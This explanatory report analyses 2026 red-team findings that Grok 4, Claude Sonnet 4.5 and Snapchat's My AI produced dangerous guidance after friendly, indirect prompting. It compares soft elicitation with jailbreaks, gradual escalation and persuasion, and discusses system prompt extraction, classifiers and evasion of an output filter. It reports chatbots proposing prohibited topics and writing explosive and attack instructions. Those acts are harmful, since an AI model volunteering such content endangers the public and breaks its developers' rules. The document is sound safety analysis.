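# Soft elicitation after system prompt exposure: whether chatbots volunteer dangerous guidance

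## System prompts, refusals and safeguard layers

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok consists of a large language model, which is a program that continues text, and a product built around it. The model's developer, or the business that runs the product, places instructions called the system prompt before the conversation, and the model reads them with every message the user sends. The system prompt typically covers tone, format and subjects to avoid. Developers also train their models to decline requests for prohibited content, and a reply that does so is called a refusal.

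Soft elicitation draws out prohibited content through indirect, friendly conversation that never names it, whereas the best-known way around a refusal is to disguise a forbidden request. In March 2026 Mindgard, a security firm that sells AI testing, reported that xAI's chatbot Grok had offered detailed guidance on dangerous activities after revealing its system prompt, although the tester had not explicitly asked for any. Judging such a claim requires knowing how a chatbot produces a reply and which of its safeguards the system prompt contains.

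### How a chatbot produces a reply

*Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open AI models, explains how a chat model processes a conversation as one continuous text. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, then on text laid out as a series of messages. In both stages, the model's task is to continue a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each message has a role, commonly system, user or assistant, and "assistant" means the model itself. Before the model runs, software joins all the messages into a single sequence, usually with markers that show where each message starts and which role it has. For many models, the software also adds a final marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then generates the text that follows.

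Commercial products put more into the sequence. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, distinguishes system messages, which come from OpenAI, from developer messages, which come from the business that builds an application. Both count as system prompt under the definition above. The sequence can also include tool messages, such as the output of a program the model has called. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adds retrieved content to the list. The user sees only part of the sequence and, as OpenAI notes, may not know that system or developer messages exist.

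A kitchen goods shop, for example, runs a chatbot on its website. The system prompt asks for short, cheerful answers and forbids one topic, the new kettle, until its launch in November. A customer asks how to descale an old kettle, and the model receives the system prompt and the question and writes an answer. The customer then asks whether a better kettle is on the way. The model now receives the system prompt, the first question, its own answer and the new question, because it has no memory of the first exchange apart from this transcript. If it replies that it cannot talk about the new kettle yet, it has refused but also confirmed that a new kettle exists. That reply becomes part of the text from which the model generates its third reply, so a customer who next asks about colours is building on information the chatbot supplied.

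If the customer asks why the chatbot is being evasive and it recites its instruction, the model gets no new information about the shop's rules, because the instruction was in the text from the start. But the customer now knows the rule, and the model's next reply will continue a transcript in which the assistant has disclosed something the shop may have wanted to keep private.

Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant's earlier turn should carry no weight. The *Model Spec* ranks every instruction by its source, with OpenAI's fixed rules at the top, then system messages, developer messages and user messages, and it gives the assistant's own earlier messages no authority. It adds that the assistant should not let lower-ranking content, including its own previous messages, influence how it interprets higher-ranking principles. This is an aim, and the same document acknowledges that production models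 do not yet fully reflect it. OpenAI has since revised the text, and the changes it lists in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not mention the order of authority. The aim is difficult to meet because everything in the sequence can affect what the model writes next, so training has to teach the model to discount some of what it reads.

When a ChatGPT conversation grows longer than the model can process, the software shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts. OpenAI warns that the user may not know which parts the model still has. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, may append a reminder to the user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions over a long conversation, according to *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published system prompt for one of its current models. This suggests that instructions at the start of a text don't always keep their full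 force to the end.

### Four places for a safeguard

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it continues a text, so that it tends to decline certain requests. These trained refusals can draw on the system prompt, the earlier turns and the new message, but in principle they also work without a system prompt. The model has no written rule for these refusals that it could print out. It may describe its own habits if someone asks, but that description is also generated text.

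A rule in the system prompt is part of the text the model reads. in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* ("System instructions"), an article on a Greek news site, describes such rules as a quick way to adjust a chatbot without another long and expensive round of training. It gives the example of Grok, which produced antisemitic output in July 2025. xAI then removed a line from the system prompt that had encouraged the chatbot to offend people who are politically correct.

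The effect of written rules on refusals varies from model to model, and in Grok 4 it seems to have been considerable. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that putting the company's refusal policy into the system prompt enabled the model to refuse far more harmful requests, because it reasoned explicitly over the policy before answering. xAI tested this with thousands of harmful requests in several languages and had another model grade the replies. Grok 4 answered almost none of them, and at most 1% when the testers added a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model give content that its training or instructions tell it to refuse. The card gives no separate figure for the model without the policy. However, CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported in July 2025 that the security company SplxAI had run more than 1,000 attack scenarios against Grok 4 and found it "really easy to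 jailbreak" without a system prompt. SplxAI's finding is about deliberate attacks, but it agrees with xAI's account that the model refused far fewer harmful requests when it relied on its training alone.

The wording of the policy also matters. xAI instructs Grok 4 to decline queries that show clear intent to engage in activities threatening severe and imminent harm, and it built its test set from requests that show such intent. A user who never makes such a request falls outside the literal terms of the policy, and the low answer rates are weak evidence of how the model handles that user's conversation. Anthropic's rule is broader. In its prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic tells Claude to judge the cumulative output of a conversation about weapons or attack plans, to stop even if each step seemed small, and not to treat earlier help as permission for more. A model may not follow this rule, but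 the rule does cover the whole conversation as well as the latest question.

An input classifier is a separate model that checks the user's message before the chatbot answers. Because it takes no part in the conversation, a user cannot persuade it as they might persuade the chatbot, although it can still miss harmful messages. xAI applies such filters to Grok 4, in both the consumer product and the developer version, to reject classes of harmful requests that include biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. The company also describes narrow filters for help with biological and chemical weapons, but does not specify whether these examine the question or the reply. It considered the refusal policy sufficient for hacking. When xAI last updated the model card in August 2025, some prohibited subjects therefore had several safeguards, while others relied mainly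 on the model itself refusing.

An output classifier is a separate model that checks the chatbot's reply before or while the user sees it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced Anthropic's best-known system of this kind, paired one with an input classifier. The output classifier read the reply as it appeared but not the question that had prompted it, which limited it because a sentence can look harmless until one knows what it answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which assesses the incoming message first and then examines the reply in small batches, each in the context of the full conversation. Separate models that judge a reply together with the turns before it are more generally called conversation-level classifiers. The 2026 paper also uses probes, small classifiers that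 read the chatbot's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while writing) and so need very little extra computing.

These differences determine which safeguards can work against soft elicitation. If the user names nothing prohibited, an input classifier that reads one message at a time has little to detect. The first clear sign of trouble may be the chatbot's own reply, which an output classifier can catch if the developer has trained it to recognise the subject.

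### What an exposed system prompt reveals

Exposing a system prompt reveals only one of the four safeguards, the rules in the prompt itself. The trained refusals remain in the weights, and the classifiers are separate models with their own instructions. A prompt can still mention the classifiers. Anthropic's published text for Opus 5 names six reminders and warnings that the company may send to Claude when a classifier fires or another condition is met, but it does not explain what makes a classifier fire.

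The contents of exposed prompts are often mundane. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the applications tested on each commercial platform leaked system prompt content. About 52% of the developers whose applications leaked had included instructions meant to prevent it. One travel-planning application exposed a working access key to a map service, which a stranger could have used at the developer's expense. Rules for defending the underlying model against jailbreaks and similar attacks appeared in only 0.8% of cases. Someone who obtains a system prompt may therefore learn a lot about a product but very little about how to defeat its safeguards.

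A system prompt can become known in three ways, which affect a conversation differently. The first is publication by the developer. xAI publishes prompts for Grok's consumer products and Anthropic does so for the Claude apps, though neither record is complete. Anthropic explains on its *System prompts* page that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports asking Claude about a rule missing from the published text. Claude attributed the rule to additional blocks that depend on which features are switched on. That is the model's own account, although it fits Anthropic's statement. In July 2025, Willison found that the line xAI had blamed for Grok's antisemitic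 replies did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts.

Alternatively, somebody may have extracted the prompt earlier by getting the model to reveal it in conversation, and then shared it. In.gr reports that Ásgeir Thor Johnson, a hobbyist from Iceland, persuaded the most popular chatbots to reveal their instructions and posted the results, which run from 2,300 to 27,000 words per chatbot. As with publication by the developer, the model receives the same text at the start of a new conversation as it would have otherwise, so any knowledge the user has of the prompt can affect the replies only through what the user writes.

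When a model discloses its system prompt during a conversation, the disclosed text or paraphrase joins the transcript, and the model reads it again at every later turn. Not all developers treat this as a breach. xAI said in 2025 that it deliberately does not protect its prompts because users should be able to see what it asks of Grok. Yet Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, relayed a user's report that the more expensive Heavy version, unlike regular Grok 4, declined to show its instructions and sometimes stopped after starting to print them. An output check seems to have caused these interruptions, but it is unclear why xAI treated the two versions differently.

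A system prompt disclosed by regular Grok 4 may contain little that users could not already read on xAI's public page, and a model that discloses it has not necessarily lost any other safeguard. Nayan and colleagues treat extraction and jailbreaking as related but distinct aims: techniques for one can help with the other, but success at one does not establish success at the other. In Mindgard's summary, the system prompt came out first and the dangerous guidance followed, but that order alone does not show that the disclosure led to the guidance. Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether gentle conversation after a disclosure can lead a model to volunteer dangerous guidance, meaning that it proposes or produces prohibited content on a topic the user has not named. If it can, the second is whether the disclosure causes this or the same friendly conversation would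 have produced the guidance with the system prompt still hidden.

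## What testers reported about Grok, Claude and Snapchat in 2026

Between March and May 2026, Mindgard published three posts about chatbots that had given its tester dangerous guidance. The first covered Grok 4, the second Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the third Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, along with a further test of Claude. Mindgard is the only source for these results. When it published them, xAI and Anthropic had not given it a substantive answer, and Snap, which owns Snapchat, had replied that it did not consider the behaviour a direct security vulnerability. The posts include Grok's system prompt and parts of the conversations, so readers can compare Mindgard's conclusions with its evidence.

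### Grok 4

Mindgard's *Why did Grok generate bomb recipes*, published on 18 March 2026, describes an audit that began on 11 February. The tester wanted Grok 4's system prompt and asked a friendly question about the chatbot's rules. Grok discussed them, then disclosed its instructions, which Mindgard prints in an appendix. The tester next invited Grok to produce something it would normally withhold, without naming a subject. Grok replied with a numbered list of eight subjects and offered to write about any of them without warnings or disclaimers.

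Two of the eight concerned making illegal drugs. Three others covered money laundering, taking over people's online accounts and poisons that are hard to detect. The remaining three, which were less plainly criminal, covered how to disappear from government and financial records, how someone might exploit the tester's own account details, and which countries run the most effective hacking operations against private individuals. The item about account details mentioned the tester's location, time zone and subscription. The system prompt supplies this kind of information in every conversation, so Grok could have used it even if it had not disclosed the prompt.

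A chatbot can list subjects that it will not or cannot write about, so Mindgard gave Grok another free choice to see whether it would follow through. An output filter stopped the first attempt, but the tester evaded it. Grok then wrote step-by-step instructions for making an explosive and ended by offering a more powerful version.

Mindgard's 5 May post, *Claude eagerly offers instructions to make explosives used in terrorist attacks*, describes the same episode slightly differently. The tester recalls asking Grok to pick a number from its list and Grok choosing the item on explosives, but none of the eight printed items is about explosives. Grok may have written a second list that Mindgard left out, or the tester may have misremembered two steps as one. Either way, the published conversation is incomplete at the point where Grok moved from offering guidance to giving it.

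Mindgard concludes that "None of this was solicited" and that its tester had only tried to elicit the system prompt. Both statements are hard to accept, because the tester had asked for content from beyond Grok's limits, and Grok's reply began by noting that the user had explicitly asked for this. Grok did volunteer the topics of drugs and explosives, which the tester had not named. But if a customer asked the kitchen goods shop's chatbot for something it was not supposed to tell anyone, and it revealed the new kettle, few people would call the answer unsolicited, even though the customer never mentioned kettles.

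Grok's closing offer of a more powerful explosive is better evidence of volunteering, because the tester had not asked for anything further. But the tester had already set up the exchange as a challenge, and chatbots often end a reply by offering to continue. Mindgard concedes in the May post that the model "is not spontaneously volunteering dangerous advice" and that the behaviour does not arise in an entirely innocent chat. It still claims that a chatbot that has started to break restrictions will suggest worse material without being asked.

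Because the invitation named no subject, it may also have fallen outside xAI's refusal policy, which applies only when harmful intent is clear. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated six weeks before the audit, kept that condition and described stronger safeguards for prompts that carry a foreseeable risk of large-scale violence, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. The instructions for an explosive are harder to explain this way, because the danger was in the reply itself.

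### Whether Grok broke a rule by disclosing its prompt

Mindgard calls the pattern a "guardrail collapse effect", in which getting past one restriction makes the rest fail. It compares this with the abstinence violation effect, the psychologist Alan Marlatt's term for breaking a resolution once and then giving it up altogether. The comparison holds only if Grok broke a rule by disclosing its system prompt, which is unclear. The printed prompt bars Grok from mentioning its guidelines unless the user explicitly asks for them, which implies that Grok may share them with a user who asks.

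xAI's openness about its prompts points the same way. The company began publishing them after an incident in May 2025 and promised regular updates, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a non-profit organisation's assessment of AI developers. A chatbot that shows its instructions under these conditions may simply be doing what its developer wants.

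Mindgard stresses that its tester asked gently about the rules and did not demand the text. If that doesn't count as an explicit request, Grok did disclose more than the line permits, which would support Mindgard's case. But this would still be a generous reading of a confidentiality exception, which is far from abandoning rules about explosives.

The disclosed text also contains little that would restrain Grok. Most of it describes tools for running code and searching the web and the social network X, and sets rules about format and sources. It refers to a block labelled as policy that does not appear in the appendix. xAI's model card had described putting the refusal policy into the system prompt, so Grok may have left out the part that matters most for refusals, or xAI may have moved or removed that part by February 2026. Mindgard does not resolve this, and describes the recovered text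 as a substantial portion of the prompt in one place and as the full instruction in another.

If the policy was missing, the tester learned little from the disclosure about what Grok would refuse. The disclosure could then have affected later replies only by becoming part of the transcript, or by setting a tone in which Grok and the tester discussed Grok's limits together. The tester's invitation did not rely on any particular line of the prompt. Mindgard warns more generally that attackers can use an exposed prompt to manipulate how a model interprets requests, which may be true of other prompts.

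### One conversation without a comparison

The evidence is a single conversation, which Mindgard published in part, with the dangerous passages redacted. Redacting them is responsible, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the instructions were accurate, and Mindgard reports no assessment by an explosives expert. The published prompt is time-stamped the evening of 12 February, a day after the date Mindgard gives for the discovery. This could reflect a second session or a difference in time zones, and Mindgard does not mention repeating the test.

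Repeating a test matters because chatbots usually pick each token partly by chance, so the same text can get a different answer each time. A single run that produces dangerous instructions shows that the failure is possible, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how often it occurs. A conversation that led to dangerous instructions in one run out of a hundred would be a different problem for xAI from one that did so nearly every time.

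Mindgard also did not report a control, a comparison conversation that leaves out the suspected cause. To learn whether the disclosure mattered, the tester could have sent the same invitation in new conversations that never mentioned the system prompt. The tester could also have asked directly for the instructions. Mindgard asserts that Grok would have refused such a request immediately, and uses this contrast to argue that the soft approach was more effective than asking directly.

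That assertion is doubtful. *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reported that Grok 4 had answered direct requests in several dangerous categories in July 2025, without any elaborate technique. xAI had seven months to improve its safeguards before Mindgard's audit, so the earlier result does not prove that a direct request would still have worked, but it does make the comparison necessary. CyberScoop also reported SplxAI's finding that Grok 4 was easy to jailbreak without a system prompt. Together, these findings raise the possibility that the refusals were weak before the tester asked about any rules.

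### Claude Sonnet 4.5

In the Claude post, Mindgard describes a conversation of about 25 turns. The tester began by trying to find out whether different models have different banned words, which could help someone identify the model behind an anonymous chatbot. The conversation turned into an attack in which the tester used flattery, deference, time pressure and false statements about Claude's own output. Claude started to propose ways of testing its limits, which came to include malicious code and weapons. By the end it had written a crude program that destroys data, short instructions on other dangerous subjects and, according to Mindgard, precise instructions for making an explosive.

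Mindgard emphasises that the tester never asked for explosives or weapons by name. Claude suggested the topics, but the tester still made a request by choosing the item that mentioned malicious code and weapons, returning to it later, and pressing for longer and fuller answers.

Mindgard argues that such indirectly worded conversations do not trigger the same filters as a direct request. This is plausible for an input classifier that checks only the latest message, but the post does not establish which classifiers Anthropic was running or what they detected. The app's panel for summarising Claude's reasoning showed nothing for the final step, although the reply appeared. Some part of the product may have flagged the content as unsuitable without blocking it.

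Mindgard credits a single approving word with the last step, from risky material to the explosive. The word came after two dozen turns of pressure, during which Claude's answers had already become more detailed several times. The tester did not rerun the conversation with a neutral reply instead, so the word may have had no special effect.

Mindgard also blames Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out the values the company wants Claude to hold. It quotes lines about Claude deserving respectful engagement and being able to insist on dignity, and argues that they made Claude susceptible to praise. It attributes these lines to both the constitution and the system prompt, which are different documents. Testing the theory would require a version of Claude without the lines, or another model that had never received them. Mindgard reports neither comparison, and flattery might have worked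 just as well without the lines.

This case differs from Grok's in the role of the system prompt. The tester already knew the quoted lines and used them to plan the approach, but describes no extraction during the conversation. If the report is accurate, Claude volunteered dangerous topics without first disclosing its instructions. Relying on prior knowledge of the prompt is still a form of exposure, but Claude had no earlier disclosure of its own in the transcript to build on.

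Mindgard's published timelines date the Claude audit to 6 and 7 February, before the Grok audit began on the 11th. The May post, however, presents the Claude test as a follow-up to the Grok result, meant to see whether other leading models would behave the same way. Given the dates, the two cases are better understood as separate explorations by the same tester than as a finding and its planned replication.

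Mindgard's *CNN investigation found eight of ten AI chatbots give school shooting planning*, published a day after the Claude post, refers to the same conversation but gives two different versions of Claude as the model tested, Sonnet 4.5 in one passage and Sonnet 4.6 in another. This may be a slip, but anyone trying to reproduce the result needs to know which version the tester used.

Even a clear success might not meet Anthropic's standard for a jailbreak. In June 2026 another tester, known as Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have jailbroken a later model, Claude Fable 5, and published what was allegedly its system prompt. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true one would have to bypass the core safeguards and deliver meaningful assistance. Anthropic was not replying to Mindgard, but by the same standard, the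 important question about the Sonnet conversation would be whether the instructions helped someone who could not otherwise have made the explosive, which readers cannot judge from redacted screenshots.

### The CNN test and Snapchat's My AI

Mindgard turned to Snapchat after CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a joint test in March 2026. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and brought 18 scenarios about violent attacks to ten chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The test did not include Grok. Eight of the ten chatbots were willing to assist, and about 75% of all replies contained help, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

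Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight chatbots assisted in more than half of their replies, whereas Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Claude also discouraged the supposed attackers in 76% of its replies. The testers raised violence openly, so many chatbots evidently assisted without indirect prompting. According to eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals*, however, the researchers moved gradually from grievance and distress towards practical planning, rather than always opening with a blunt request.

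The test was larger and more systematic than any of Mindgard's, but Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes its findings as apparently limited in scope and statistical rigour. It covered ten products and one set of scenarios, so the figures may not apply to other subjects or to adult users.

Mindgard says in its follow-up post that it got the last two chatbots, Claude and My AI, to give the same kind of guidance, for a score of ten out of ten. That score is misleading because CNN and CCDH tried the same scenarios on every chatbot and counted the replies, while Mindgard used its own methods on these two until they failed. Claude and My AI had also usually but not always refused in the original test, so their later failures were less of a reversal than the score suggests.

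The tester first extracted My AI's system prompt, then persuaded the chatbot to describe a persona that rejected its rules. Under that persona, My AI gave advice about attacking a school. The tester had named the subject, and Mindgard acknowledges asking for the content, so the case is a jailbreak that involved extraction and offers little evidence about whether chatbots volunteer dangerous guidance. Several of the printed replies are vague encouragement, but Mindgard also reports detailed instructions for an explosive.

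The tester later found that one or two messages, without the extraction or the persona, also produced prohibited replies, though with less detail. Mindgard does not specify whether the tester sent them in a new conversation. If the tester did not, the earlier exchange could have contributed to their success.

In the second Claude test, the tester continued from the earlier explosives output and showed Claude the news that it had reportedly refused to help plan a school shooting. Claude then wrote a plan. Mindgard insists that it never asked for one, but the tester had introduced the topic, so this was not volunteering either. The plan appeared after "a few rerolls", meaning that the tester had Claude regenerate its reply until the result changed. Mindgard does not say how many attempts failed. Rerolls can make an uncommon failure look easy to produce. For example, a chatbot that gives a prohibited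 reply one time in twenty has about a 23% chance of giving at least one in five independent attempts.

The conversations differ in ways that matter for both volunteering and the effect of disclosure:

| Case | System prompt disclosed first? | Who named the topic? | Number of turns | Repeats? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Yes | Grok, after the tester invited content it would normally withhold | Not stated; at least four user messages | None reported |
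| Claude Sonnet 4.5, explosive | No; the tester already knew some instruction text | Claude; the tester chose from its suggestions | About 25 | None reported |
| Claude, school attack | No new disclosure described | The tester, by sharing news coverage | Not stated | A few rerolls, with no count of failures |
| My AI, longer method | Yes | The tester | Several | Several replies shown, with no success rate |
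| My AI, shorter method | Not needed | The tester | One or two | No success rate |

Grok 4 is the only case in which the chatbot both disclosed its system prompt during the conversation and chose the topics itself. In the Claude conversation about explosives, the chatbot chose the topics but had not disclosed its prompt first. Snapchat's My AI comes closest to a comparison, because the tester tried it with and without extracting its prompt, and both methods worked. The method that used the extracted prompt was longer and produced more detailed replies, but it also added a persona, so the extra detail could have come from either the prompt or the persona.

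## How soft elicitation differs from a jailbreak

US officials were warning people about elicitation before ChatGPT existed. *Elicitation* (2021), a guide from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) for companies that do classified work, defines it as a structured way of communicating that extracts predetermined information from people without them knowing that anyone is collecting it. The FBI's *Elicitation Techniques* defines it as collecting information that is not readily available, and doing so without raising suspicion that the collector wants specific facts.

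The collector avoids asking directly for the information. An engineer who would never state a system's range may still say "a little more than that" when someone suggests a figure. The collector may also say something false, hoping an expert will correct it, or feign ignorance, hoping an academic will explain. DCSA attributes the success of these methods to ordinary traits, such as the wish to seem polite and helpful, even to strangers, and the tendency to underestimate the value of information. Disclosures that may be harmless individually can together give the collector what he wanted.

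The Department of the Interior's *Elicitation & Recruitment* (2020) warns that elicitation is hard to recognise and that the person using it can easily deny wrongdoing. The term is also used in social engineering, the practice of manipulating people into giving away information or access. *2025 Foundational Application of Social Engineering*, a post by Social-Engineer, a company in that field, says the target should provide the information willingly and remember a pleasant exchange.

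Mindgard's tester did something close to this when extracting Grok's system prompt, a specific target that the tester approached through a friendly question about rules. *Emergent Architectural Leakage in Frontier Models* (2026), from another security firm, SpecterOps, describes a tester who used sympathy and curiosity to get Claude to talk about its own infrastructure. Claude explained that when it wrote text in a certain format, something outside the chat acted on it and sent back results. The tester called the approach social engineering. The excerpted exchange was about how Claude works and contained no dangerous instructions.

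The older definition fits the rest of the Grok conversation less well. A spy hides a predetermined target, whereas the tester left the subject open and told Grok that the aim was to cross its limits. The Claude conversation about explosives is closer to the official guide, because the tester used flattery and false statements, which DCSA lists. But even there, the tester had not chosen explosives in advance. Soft elicitation, as Mindgard applies it to dangerous content, is therefore indirect and friendly like the original technique, but has no fixed target.

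Secrecy also works differently with a chatbot than with a person. A person may not notice that a conversation has a purpose, but a chatbot processes the whole transcript each time it replies. The user can instead conceal the signal that the safeguards are meant to detect, usually a request for something prohibited.

### Five kinds of input

The kitchen goods shop's chatbot, which must not discuss the new kettle before November, can illustrate the different approaches. In a direct request, a customer asks what the new kettle costs. In a single-prompt jailbreak, the customer hides the same question inside another task. In gradual escalation, the customer starts with kettles in general and gets closer to the new one over several messages. In persuasion, the customer asks about the new kettle openly but adds a social reason to answer, such as a claim to be important. In soft elicitation, the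 customer chats about the chatbot's job and invites it to share something interesting, and the chatbot is the first to mention the new kettle.

These differences affect what each safeguard can detect:

| Kind of input | Who names the prohibited topic? | Does any single user message look harmful? | Which safeguards could notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | The user | Yes | All of them |
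| Single-prompt jailbreak | Usually the user, often in disguise | Often, unless the disguise works | An input classifier trained on similar disguises; an output classifier |
| Gradual escalation | The user, late or in pieces | Often not | A conversation-level classifier; an output classifier |
| Persuasion | The user | Yes | All of them, as with a direct request |
| Soft elicitation | The chatbot | Often not, though an invitation to break rules may | An output classifier; a conversation-level classifier |

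A safeguard may still miss evidence of harm in the places listed in the table. Real conversations also mix the categories. For example, Mindgard's tester used persuasion on Claude throughout, but to support an open invitation rather than a specific request.

Gradual escalation is the easiest of the other four to confuse with soft elicitation, because both can consist of harmless-looking messages. United Nations University describes an attack of this type on GPT-5 in which each prompt seemed benign to filters that check one message at a time, but together the prompts steered the model towards dangerous content. OECD's *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that researchers at the security company NeuralTrust obtained instructions for illegal activities from Grok 4 by combining two such methods. In these attacks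 the user knows what content they want and steers the chatbot towards it, whereas in soft elicitation the chatbot does at least the last part of the steering itself.

A safeguard that reads the whole conversation could catch both soft elicitation and jailbreaks, depending largely on its instructions. *Lattice* (2026), a paper on safeguards for chatbots, includes instructions for a monitor to look for dangerous subjects, as well as for users who solicit boundary-pushing content or make repeated, escalating requests. This monitor should flag the invitation that Grok received, even though it named no subject. It would have less reason to flag the tester's messages to Claude, which were mostly praise and offers of time. The monitor is also instructed not to react to playful conversations in which everyone remains respectful, so a friendly conversation might be exempt until the chatbot itself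 proposed something dangerous.

### What the persuasion experiments measured

Mindgard credits flattery and time pressure with much of its success against Claude. University of Pennsylvania researchers have tested both, along with five other persuasion techniques, in controlled experiments. *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* (Schneier, 2025) summarises the first study, which used a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers chose two requests that the model should ideally refuse, one for an insult and one for instructions to make a regulated drug. They applied each technique to each request and paired every resulting prompt with a control prompt of similar length, tone and context. They ran each prompt 1,000 times, for a total of 28,000 conversations.

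The model insulted the user in 28.1% of the control conversations and 67.4% of those that used persuasion. For the drug question, compliance rose from 38.5% to 76.5%. The researchers repeated every prompt and had a comparison for each, so they could attribute the difference to the wording far more confidently than they could from a single conversation.

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All three are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers asked each model how to make six regulated substances, using the same seven principles of persuasion and a matched control for each. They ran 500 conversations for every combination, 126,000 in total. Another language model graded each reply as a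 refusal, a partial answer or a full answer, and its grades agreed strongly with those of two human raters.

Across the whole experiment, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The size of the increase varied widely. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, one appeal to shared identity raised Haiku's compliance from 6% to 66% for a single substance.

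The researchers deliberately chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, because a persuasion effect would be invisible if the models always refused or always complied. Figures such as 35.3% therefore do not estimate how often these models answer drug questions in general. Persuasion might also have much less effect on requests that the models almost always refuse, such as those for explosives.

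The increase of 16 percentage points was well below the roughly 40 points of the first study. Meincke and colleagues attribute the difference to the first study's model, which was smaller and did not reason, and to its easier request, the insult. The second reason seems weak, because compliance with the drug question in the first study rose by 38 points, almost as much as compliance with the insult request. The change of models probably mattered more, though the researchers also changed the substances and the prompts.

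The results for particular principles give Mindgard's account of Claude only limited support. Praise and other forms of liking raised compliance from 19% to 26%, one of the smallest effects, and the models' reasoning sometimes identified the flattery as an attempt to influence them. Scarcity, which includes time pressure, raised compliance from 54% to 63%. The researchers warn against ranking the principles because the effect depended heavily on each prompt's wording. They also tested brief prompts, whereas Mindgard's tester kept up the flattery for about 25 turns. Longer flattery could have a stronger effect, or it could just give the model more opportunities to fail.

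Commitment had by far the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. In the researchers' example, the model answered an easier, related question before receiving the prohibited one. This is an instance of carry-over, the effect of earlier turns on whether the model refuses later, and it resembles Mindgard's claim that a chatbot which has broken one restriction will go on to break others. But the control in that example had no earlier exchange, so the increase could reflect something like a tendency towards consistency, or a closely related answer in the transcript could have made the next one easier to produce.

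In all of these conversations, the user specified what they wanted. The experiments are good evidence that friendly or manipulative wording can make a model more likely to comply, but they don't show whether a model will choose a prohibited topic when the user leaves the choice open. Testing that would require prompts that don't specify a topic and graders who check the reply for any dangerous content.

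### Why a chatbot might volunteer a topic

The invitation may be part of the explanation. A user who asks a chatbot for something it would normally withhold leaves the choice of subject to the chatbot, which can decline, offer something mild or choose a prohibited subject. The request alone explains why the chatbot picks the subject, but it does not predict which of the three the chatbot will do. Grok had milder options than drug manufacture, since its own list also included a ranking of governments' hacking operations.

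Refusal training may also cover soft elicitation poorly, because developers have typically trained models to refuse harmful requests, and an invitation that names no subject doesn't contain one. To refuse in time, the model would have to detect the danger in its own reply while generating it. This is conjecture, although xAI's written refusal policy has a similar gap.

Another possible cause is that training rewards agreeable replies. Some models tend to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true and helpful, which Anthropic calls sycophancy. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models pick up social habits from human text, in which people return favours and follow through on commitments. Developers then adjust the models using the preferences of human raters, who reward polite and cooperative replies. The researchers consider this the most plausible explanation of their results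 but acknowledge that they do not know exactly why persuasion works. If this explanation is right, a user who praises a chatbot for being daring may get a daring reply. Researchers have measured how persuasion affects requests in which the user names the topic, but not whether it has the same effect when the chatbot chooses the topic.

Mindgard offers the related idea that models have read many examples of people testing boundaries and finding exceptions to rules, and so readily reproduce the pattern. It goes further and suggests that restrictions in a system prompt create an incentive to find a loophole. The first idea is plausible for a program that continues text, but Mindgard tested neither. Testing the second would require comparing the same model with more and fewer restrictions in its prompt.

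Chatbots often end replies with an offer of more help, and a count of these offers in harmful replies is the nearest thing to a count of unrequested harmful content. *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, by the campaign group CCDH, describes a 2025 test in which researchers posed as three teenagers and wrote 60 prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. They sent each prompt to ChatGPT's underlying model 20 times, for 1,200 replies. CommBox's *Fake friend*, a summary of the report, lists 638 harmful replies, of which 297 (47%) included follow-up suggestions.

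An Associated Press article carried by PBS describes the chatbot as having "volunteered" this material. Its examples, which range from music for a party involving drugs to hashtags for a post glorifying self-harm, went beyond what the user had asked for. But CCDH reported that only some of the 297 encouraged further engagement with harmful topics, so the number of harmful suggestions must be lower, though it cannot be worked out from the published total. The figures also do not include how often ChatGPT added suggestions to its harmless replies. If it did so about half the time there too, the suggestions would reflect a general tendency to offer more, which became dangerous because the conversation was already dangerous.

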